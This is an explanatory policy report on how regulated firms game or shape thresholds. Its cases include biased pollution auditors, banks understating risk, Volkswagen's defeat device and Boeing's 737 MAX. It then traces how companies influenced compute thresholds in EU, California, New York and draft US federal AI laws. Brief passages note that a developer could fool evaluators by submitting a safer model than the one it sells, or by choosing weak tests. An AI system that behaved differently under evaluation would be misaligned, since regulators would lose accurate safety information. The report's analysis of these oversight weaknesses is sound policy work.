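| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Over all four groups, accurate estimates would have raised the capital required for unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Supervisors had examined every model before approving it. The errors were worse for new loans. By 2010, the underestimate was about one percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The banks did not simply lower their estimates for existing borrowers after approval. This fits Goodhart's law, since the models became less accurate once capital depended on them. Behn and colleagues suggest that staff may have left out unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers.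 A supervisor who inspected only the model would have missed such omissions.

A more innocent explanation is that banks attract the borrowers their models misjudge, because a bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will offer that company the best terms. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this, but they doubt that it explains everything. The banks charged more interest on loans under the new rules (8.8% on average, against 7.9%), so they apparently knew that these loans were riskier. This evidence is weaker than the defaults, because the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

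The supervisors may have lacked the right data. They assessed hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues found the bias by pooling the results of all 45 banks. They also doubt that having supervisors write the models would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those models too.

Basel II had two effects that the designer of a threshold might want. It reduced the capital required of banks that used their own risk models, and it limited that benefit to the largest banks, because only they could afford to build and maintain the models. After the reform, those banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. This doesn't prove that large banks designed the rules for this purpose, and Behn and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with supervisors being either captured or naive.

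### When a bank is short of capital

If banks lower their risk estimates to reduce the capital they must hold, those with the least capital should do it most. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked for this pattern among 15 very large banks that shared loans to American borrowers between 2010 and 2013. Banks that share a loan each estimate the same borrower's chance of default, yet one bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median estimate for the same loan, and another's averaged 69% above it.

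Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, on average by 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point less in their main capital ratio. The link was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more, and for private companies, which outsiders know less about. The published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, reports the same pattern.

This is a correlation, and Plosser and Santos did not check the estimates against actual defaults. A cautious bank might both hold more capital and expect more losses. But the pattern also appeared within individual banks as their capital rose and fell, which a fixed attitude to risk can't easily explain.

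Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied trading, where a bank's forecast can be checked against its losses each day. Banks report a "value at risk", the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If a bank reports $50 million, it should lose more than that on an average of about 0.63 days in a 63-trading-day quarter. Exceeding it more often suggests that the reported figure was too low.

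Sixteen banks supplied 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. They averaged 0.54 large losses a quarter, close to what accurate forecasts would produce. But the rate rose from 0.09 a quarter before the financial crisis to 1.52 in 2007–2009. Sudden market movements explain some of that rise, so the researchers compared each bank with itself over time and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had about 1.2 more large losses in the next quarter. The link was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress and regulators most needed accurate figures.

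The penalty for inaccurate forecasts also depends on thresholds. A bank with up to four excess losses in a year stays in the regulators' "Green" zone. A fifth moves it into the "Yellow" zone, where it faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues explain that a bank in the Green zone has a strong reason to avoid a fifth excess loss, while a bank in the Yellow zone has already incurred much of the penalty and has less to lose from further under-reporting.

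That comparison comes close to showing cause and effect, provided that the quality of banks' models doesn't change abruptly at the fifth excess loss. Banks over the line probably have somewhat worse models on average, although hardly five times worse. If losses on different days are independent, even a bank with a perfect model will by chance have five or more excess losses in a 250-day year about 11% of the time. A regulator that treated every crossing as proof of dishonesty would therefore often be wrong.

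Banks can report a low risk figure without falsifying data. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported trading risk varied systematically with the simulation method a bank chose and the amount of past data it used, and that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods. An AI developer has similar freedom when it decides how many attempts a model gets at each task.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

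The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved employees of aircraft makers carry out much of its certification work. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

If the FAA judged the Boeing 737 MAX too different from earlier 737s, pilots would need training in a flight simulator. This threshold had large commercial consequences for Boeing, which had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training was required. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set the training requirements. The officials did not know that MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, could operate at low speeds,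 and they did not require simulator training.

The House of Representatives transportation committee's 2020 report on the crashes also criticised Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA but failed to pass on safety concerns. Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve such employees individually. The crashes show that an agency can apply its threshold correctly to the information it has and still get the wrong answer. One disaster isn't enough to conclude that delegation makes flying more dangerous overall, since the FAA had delegated certification work for decades while air travel became much safer.

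### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company eventually acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

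The laboratories had measured accurately, so back-checks like Gujarat's, which repeated the auditors' own procedure, would have missed the fraud. It came to light after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from cars on ordinary roads. An AI developer could deceive evaluators in a similar way by giving them a version of its model with stronger safeguards than the one it sells.

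Volkswagen is a single case of deliberate fraud, so it can't show how common such fraud is. But regulators tested diesel cars for years without noticing the fraud, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that it is rare.

### The bank cutoff and Silicon Valley Bank

A company can also avoid a duty by getting the cutoff moved. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, urged Congress to raise the cutoff, which his bank was approaching. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank grew to more than $200 billion in assets and failed in March 2023.

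The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr and published that April, concluded that the changes were partly to blame because they had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that the bank would have been about 9% short in December 2022, which might have forced it to act sooner.

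Defenders of the 2018 law reply that the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to a bank of that size. Supervisors had also found serious problems at the bank and been slow to make it fix them. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, while the stress tests of the time focused on recessions in which rates fell. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day, far more than a 9% increase in liquid assets would have covered.

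Both sides have a point, and one bank failure can't show which is right because nobody can observe the same bank under the old cutoff. Becker's request doesn't show that he caused the change, either. Many other banks wanted it, and Barney Frank, who had helped write the original law, also considered $50 billion too low. Frank was by then a director of Signature Bank, which stood to benefit and failed the same weekend.

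Silicon Valley Bank had also adjusted its own measurements. According to the Federal Reserve's review, when the bank's model showed that it had exceeded its internal limit for interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. The reported risk fell, although the bank still held the same bonds.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

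The table shows how well each piece of evidence separates the effect of self-interest from other causes, and how outsiders discovered the problem.

| Evidence | Can it show cause and effect? | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Yes, for the new rules as a package | Engineers repeated the measurements |
| German bank loans | Nearly: same borrower and year, different rules | Actual defaults and other banks' estimates |
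| Shared American loans | No, a correlation with some alternatives excluded | Other banks' estimates |
| Bank trading losses | Partly, from banks on either side of a cutoff | Daily losses |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Single case | Two crashes |
| Volkswagen | Single case | A different test, on the road |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Single case, with a disputed cause | The bank's failure |

The statistical studies relied on hundreds of factories or thousands of loans, whereas a regulator of frontier AI will see only a few major models a year from a handful of companies. In Gujarat, about 10% of the engineers' readings fell just under a limit, compared with about 37% of the hired auditors'. Suppose AI test results followed the same pattern and a regulator had ten of them. Honest testers would produce four or more results just under the cutoff only about 1% of the time, so the regulator could reasonably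 investigate whenever it saw at least four. But testers as biased as Gujarat's auditors would still avoid investigation almost half the time.

Evaluators also lack a settled way to measure an AI model's dangerous abilities. In Gujarat, the engineers used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, and it is clear whether a borrower has defaulted. But two honest teams can reach different conclusions about the same model because one put more effort into eliciting its abilities. So if an outside evaluator finds a more dangerous ability than the developer reported, that alone doesn't prove the developer was biased.

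Measurements of AI models are easier to repeat in one respect. The engineers in Gujarat typically arrived about ten days after the auditor, when a factory's emissions might have changed, but an evaluator with access to an unchanged copy of a model can rerun the developer's exact test. That would catch a developer that misreported its score, though not one that chose a weak test.

AI regulators also have less time than bank supervisors to learn from past errors. German supervisors wanted banks to use a model for at least three years before approval, and the researchers then needed five years of default data to establish that the banks' estimates were biased. AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator may still be collecting evidence about one model's tests when its successor goes on sale. With so little data, a regulator could start with the tests where a result above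 the cutoff would hurt the developer most, because German banks' estimates were least accurate where a low figure saved the most capital.

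## How far did companies shape the thresholds in AI laws?

Companies have had little visible effect on the compute figures in AI laws. They have had more effect on the rules around those figures, such as which developers are exempt, what a developer must do above the threshold, and who decides when a capability is dangerous. Public, dated drafts of the main laws show what changed and when, but rarely who asked for a change. The best evidence of who asked is lobbying papers, company letters and what politicians said afterwards.

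### OpenAI and the EU's "high-risk" category

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, had no threshold for general-purpose models. It put strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In 2022 EU lawmakers considered treating general-purpose systems as high-risk too, and in September OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing against this.

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, compared OpenAI's paper with the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. OpenAI had asked lawmakers to scrap an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people might mistake its output for human work, and the approved text did not include it. OpenAI had also wanted to exempt modest uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting a job description. Lawmakers added an exemption that an analyst at the campaign group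 Access Now thought was very close to what the company wanted.

The order of events fits successful lobbying by OpenAI, but it can't show that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had asked for a similar approach, and OpenAI said that policymakers had requested its paper. Parliament also set separate duties for developers of "foundation models" (its term for large models trained on broad data), a category OpenAI said it supported.

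### How the EU arrived at 10^25

The first compute figure to circulate widely was 10^26 operations. Markus Anderljung and colleagues offered it as an example of a simple cutoff in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), which was written by academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, among others. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure for a reporting duty, the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. A month later the figure appeared in a draft of the EU's law. Officials may well have copied it from one another. If so, company researchers helped supply the number, though they did so openly, and a round power of ten is easy to arrive at independently.

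In October 2023, Google lobbied EU policymakers against compute thresholds. Its paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* argued that two models trained with the same compute could differ greatly in safety, and pointed out that small models such as Mistral 7B performed surprisingly well. Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, and wanted voluntary codes to set both the tests and the cutoffs. Its criticism of compute was reasonable, but its proposal would have taken the cutoffs out of the law and given developers a role in setting them.

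Two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, also opposed rules for foundation models. Mistral's chief executive argued publicly that the law should regulate products, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising the company and owned shares in it. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments took a similar position in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They opposed having two tiers of foundation models and wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first.

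They didn't get this. On 28 November, Spain, which was chairing the Council of member states, circulated a two-tier draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities above 10^26 operations, and a significant effect on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users had access to it. Eight days later, negotiators had a new version, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which lowered the compute figure to 10^25 and dropped the presumption about business users from the article on classification. The final Act restored that presumption as one of the criteria the Commission can use to designate a model.

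A cutoff of 10^26 would probably have covered no model that existed at the time. The lower figure covered OpenAI's GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and the Commission said it would probably cover Google's Gemini too. So the largest change to a compute cutoff in any of these laws was against the interests of the largest companies. Neither draft includes a reason for the change or the name of anyone who requested it. Wei and colleagues heard of industry attempts to raise the cutoff, but any that continued into that final week failed.

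Smaller developers benefited more from another change made in the same eight days. The November draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The December draft kept that duty only for models with systemic risk, so a company like Mistral, whose models were well below 10^25, escaped it. The start-ups and their governments had wanted lighter rules, but no document connects them to this edit.

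Observers disagreed about who had won. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over the three governments' push for codes of conduct. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says the same negotiation severely weakened most binding duties for general-purpose AI. Both accounts can be right, because the governments lost on the two tiers but the Act left much of what developers must do above the cutoff to a voluntary Code of Practice. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* attributes the shape of the deal to proposals from the Commission and the Spanish presidency, so the lobbyists may have been pushing in a direction officials already favoured.

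### Companies and the Code of Practice

The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code. The Commission says they drew on more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Those figures show that many people could comment, but not whose comments the experts accepted.

Model developers had their own workshops with the experts. The Commission explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that developers are the Code's main addressees, and it promised all participants high-level minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received the minutes. Other organisations took part in large online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and couldn't unmute themselves. They got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant recalled officials telling them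 then that only minor changes were still possible. Google, by contrast, complained that other groups heavily outnumbered the developers.

The campaigners' best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in confidential papers to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list. The third draft made that change. This affects thresholds because developers only have to set cutoffs for the risks they must assess.

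Here a request came before a matching change, which the record doesn't show for the 10^25 threshold. But the experts could also have moved the item because the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. The Act didn't force them to move it, though, since the explanatory text in the December 2023 compromise had listed harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks. A note of the experts' reasons, or a list of everyone who had made the same request, would help settle why they moved it.

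The role of the consultants who helped run the process is weaker evidence of company influence. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl had complained about them to the European Ombudsman. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and the think tank CEPS, a member of the consortium, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as corporate members. But insiders told the campaigners that the consultants mostly organised meetings and collected or summarised contributions. A biased summary could matter, but nobody has produced an example.

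Pressure continued until the end of drafting. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. In the last weeks of drafting, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. The companies had a strong bargaining position because a voluntary code that none of them signed would have been worthless. But they split over the final text, which appeared in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

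### What the Code leaves developers to define

The final Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It doesn't set an acceptable level for any of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers choose that level themselves. They must define it in advance, in measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, so that they can't loosen the standard when a release is due. A company could still set its tiers after privately testing early versions of its next model.

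Correcting a single weak provision in the Code is also difficult. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seemed to excuse developers from some of the energy reporting that the Act requires. The Commission replied that it could judge the Code only as a whole. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* announced an inquiry into that position, with a first meeting due by March 2026. If the Commission is right about its powers, companies can keep a concession they won in one paragraph as long as the rest of the Code is good enough to approve.

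The Commission had full control of another figure, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the Commission's draft guidelines with the final version of July 2025, in which the figure rose from 10^22 operations to 10^23. Technology's Legal Edge presents the change as an adjustment to developing technology. A model with a billion parameters passes the lower figure after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training text, but needs about 17 trillion to pass the higher one. The Commission had consulted the public between the two versions. Small developers, or anyone training modest models, had the most to gain from the increase, while frontier companies were far above both figures and gained nothing directly.

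### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, began with a broader threshold than the one in SB 53. When state senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also models likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second part would have kept a dangerous model under the law even if better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to train it to below 10^26 operations.

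The bill the legislature passed in August no longer included that part. A model had to exceed 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. Wiener, the bill's sponsor, connected the cost test to start-ups and their investors, not to the frontier companies. They had complained that the law would reach start-ups as compute got cheaper, and he presented the test as a guarantee that it wouldn't. For fine-tuned versions of a covered model, the bill set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million.

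Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 is the clearest case of a company changing an AI bill. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. It wanted to remove the state's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred, and to drop a proposed new agency for frontier models. Wiener cut back that power, removed the agency, and said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, though not all. The compute threshold stayed at 10^26, and the authority to revise it would have gone to a different part of the state government, with a nine-member board that reserved one seat for the AI industry.

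Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

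Google had made much the same argument in Brussels, but Newsom's later decisions suggest that it wasn't his main reason for the veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure and adds a revenue test that further limits which developers have its main duties. The bills differed more in what they required. SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, build in a way to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information. Companies that opposed SB 1047 got lighter duties, but Newsom also heard objections from members of Congress, investors and academics, and nobody can separate their influence from the companies'.

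### From training cost to revenue

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study. One of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had argued publicly against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had invested in her AI start-up. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advised lawmakers to keep the power to replace the metric as well as the number. It also recommended third-party evaluation, which SB 53 doesn't require. The report doesn't seem to have been written to support either Li's position or the firm's.

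The study questioned general thresholds based on developer size, since a small company can build a powerful model, but California adopted one. In July 2025 Anthropic had proposed exempting developers below a certain size from transparency rules, and suggested annual revenue of about $100 million or research and capital spending of about $1 billion as possible cutoffs. In September, legislators amended SB 53 so that its main duties applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

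Anthropic may have given lawmakers the idea of a revenue test, but they didn't use its numbers, and they left out its alternative test based on spending. It also isn't obvious how Anthropic gained. Its revenue was far above both the threshold it proposed and the one in the bill. The higher of the two exempted more of its smaller competitors, which counts against the theory that it wanted to burden them. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month and called the 10^26 threshold an acceptable starting point, but warned that it could miss some powerful models.

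OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with SB 53 if it had signed the EU's Code or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law allows something similar only for reporting safety incidents. Between the July and September versions of the bill, the legislature also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Industry groups had objected to the bill's burdens, but the legislature didn't explain the removal.

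New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with thresholds close to those of SB 1047. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. News reports described heavy lobbying by technology companies and said she had first proposed replacing most of the text with California's. She justified this by saying the two states should have a common standard.

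The agreed amendments mostly helped large developers. They removed a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, and cut the maximum penalty for a repeated violation from $30 million to $3 million. But they also lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe from at least 100 to more than 50, which a company would have had no reason to ask for. Copying California explains all of the threshold changes, though lobbying may be why Hochul wanted to do so.

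The companies were again divided over New York's law. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it while calling for a federal law. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target when he ran for Congress.

| Text | Compute cutoff | Other size test | Harm figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft, 28 November 2023 | Over 10^26 | 10,000 business users | None |
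| EU draft, 6 December 2023 | Over 10^25 | None in the classification article | None |
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Over 10^26, or similar performance | None | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Same |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
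| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Same as SB 53 |

New York's switch from a cost test to a revenue test is less generous to large companies than it looks, because it can keep them covered as compute gets cheaper. Suppose a developer trains on Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and renting for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If the price of compute halves, the same run costs $70 million. That is below the threshold in New York's original cost test, but the amended test would still cover a developer with $1 billion in revenue.

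### Do compute thresholds protect large companies?

Critics of compute thresholds say they protect incumbents, while supporters say the opposite. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says one advantage of the thresholds is that regulators can focus on potentially dangerous models without burdening small companies, universities or individual researchers.

For now, the supporters have the stronger argument at the 10^26 threshold. Few start-ups can spend $140 million on one training run, and those that can are exempt from the main American duties until their revenue passes $500 million. By the same calculation, a training run at 10^25 costs about $14 million, which many venture-backed companies can afford, and the EU has no revenue test for its stricter class.

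The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations also covers more models each year. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and at that rate the largest training runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. The paper also estimates that a threshold rising with the largest training run would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to exceed the EU's threshold within months.

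Mistral was one of the companies the EU threshold covered. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. In January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold before the rules took effect that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). Raising the threshold would have helped Mistral, but independent experts have also called for an update. A Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons, a law firm, that the threshold should change over time. By April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to changing it.

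If the EU's compute threshold stays where it is, the critics' argument will get stronger there, because more of the companies above the threshold will be small. That wouldn't show that the incumbents planned it. Google argued against any compute cutoff in 2023, and there is no public record of a large American developer asking the EU to keep this one low.

Compute thresholds would also have been a poor way for a company to burden its rivals. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models alarmed American investors in January 2025, trained V3, a model with 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

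## What happened when Anthropic drafted a federal threshold?

Anthropic published a proposal on frontier AI in June 2026, then privately shared a federal bill it had written on the same subject with a few congressional offices. The bill leaked in October. In several places it was easier on developers than the published proposal.

### The public proposal

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommended rules written mainly for the US federal government. The rules would impose duties only on developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these conditions at least once a year. Anthropic added that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a capability threshold might make sense.

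The compute cutoff is a tenth of the one in the state laws, but the lower cutoff adds only companies that meet the revenue or spending test and whose largest models used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The journalist 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, counted five companies that met both conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That is at the low end of Brookings' estimate for SB 53.

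Anthropic's revenue test is also narrower than California's because it counts only revenue from AI. A manufacturer with $20 billion in sales, $50 million of it from AI, would exceed California's revenue cutoff but would not meet Anthropic's second condition unless it spent $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's $500 million revenue cutoff is also about five times the one it suggested in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

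Companies above the threshold would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish summaries of the results, report serious incidents within 15 days and engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. The researchers in Gujarat had used much the same remedies on pollution auditors.

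Anthropic found it harder to say how a government should stop a dangerous model, and offered a range of options. Under one, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. Its evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. An assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

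The first is much easier to prove than the last, because showing that a report is missing doesn't require forecasting an attack. Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to sue the developer.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, released an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with the framework. He took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. He wrote that if frontier models don't meet high safety standards, their release "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

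### The leaked draft

Politico reported on the draft on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

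Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each lab periodically. The lab could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves.

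To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. No other federal agency or official could halt a frontier model unilaterally.

The table compares the draft with the framework that it was meant to put into legal language.

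| | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Any of four, including missing reports and a poor evaluation | An imminent risk above the harm figures |
| Causes that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research that worsens them | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Who orders the block | Agency, or a court as one option | Court only |
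| Who checks the evaluators | Government standards, possibly with licences | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Who pays the evaluators | Government or a pooled fund suggested | The lab may pay |
| State laws on frontier AI | Stay in force unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides the main ones |
| Later changes | Yearly review of which developers are covered | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

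The draft left out the framework's fourth cause, automated research, but this matters less than the other differences. The framework included automated research because it could worsen the other three risks, so a catastrophe it helped cause might still count under one of them. The draft also dealt with automated research elsewhere.

Anthropic's draft takes its harm figures from California's SB 53. In SB 53 they define the risks that a developer has to assess and write about, but in the draft they define when the government may stop a model. The draft's wording is also stricter, since it requires an imminent risk, while SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" one.

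Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model has a 10% chance of enabling a biological attack that kills 2,000 people within the next three years. That is an average of 200 deaths, and a large developer in California would have to address the risk in its safety framework. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could easily lose in court, because it would have to convince a judge that the attack was imminent even though it probably won't happen and might be years away.

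陈 observes that no publicly disclosed AI incident had reached the draft's threshold. This is weaker evidence that the threshold was too high, because a threshold for catastrophes should rarely be met and a model can pose a serious risk before it has hurt anyone. Critics have a stronger case against the word "imminent" than against the number 50.

### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a bill on the same subject. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They introduced a version of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. LawAI describes months of negotiation over the June draft. Obernolte had long wanted a Democratic partner for a preemption bill, one that would make federal law override state law. Trahan wrote that the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could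 do in cybersecurity had motivated her to support one.

The June discussion draft used the same harm figures in its definition of catastrophic risk, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act Proposing Federal Preemption* (2026). The criticism that those figures are too high therefore applies to the June draft too.

Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's had none of the standards or licensing requirements that Hashim says the FRONTIER Act has. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expected auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Gujarat's auditors competed this way. The draft bans payment that depends on the result, but that wouldn't prevent this kind of competition.

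Both bills would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave other state laws, such as those on child safety, in place. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that the June draft would spare state laws of "general applicability" and rules on companion chatbots. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that this probably made it harder than under existing law to get a court order restricting a frontier model.

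Overriding state law would have been easier to defend if the federal rules could improve. The June discussion draft authorised $100 million a year for three years for a Center for AI Standards and Innovation inside the Commerce Department. Anthropic's draft gave the department no power to set standards for evaluators or to decide what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden too, only Congress could have tightened the rules.

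Hashim, who is harsh about the rest of Anthropic's bill, considers it an improvement on the FRONTIER Act in its security requirements and its handling of automated AI research and models that escape containment. These provisions would have cost Anthropic money too, so the bill didn't only serve the company's interests.

The FRONTIER Act wasn't a neutral measure of the public interest either. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* calls the June version the best-drafted federal AI bill to date. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the bill's federal framework did not justify taking away states' ability to pass their own safeguards.

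### Is 10^25 too low?

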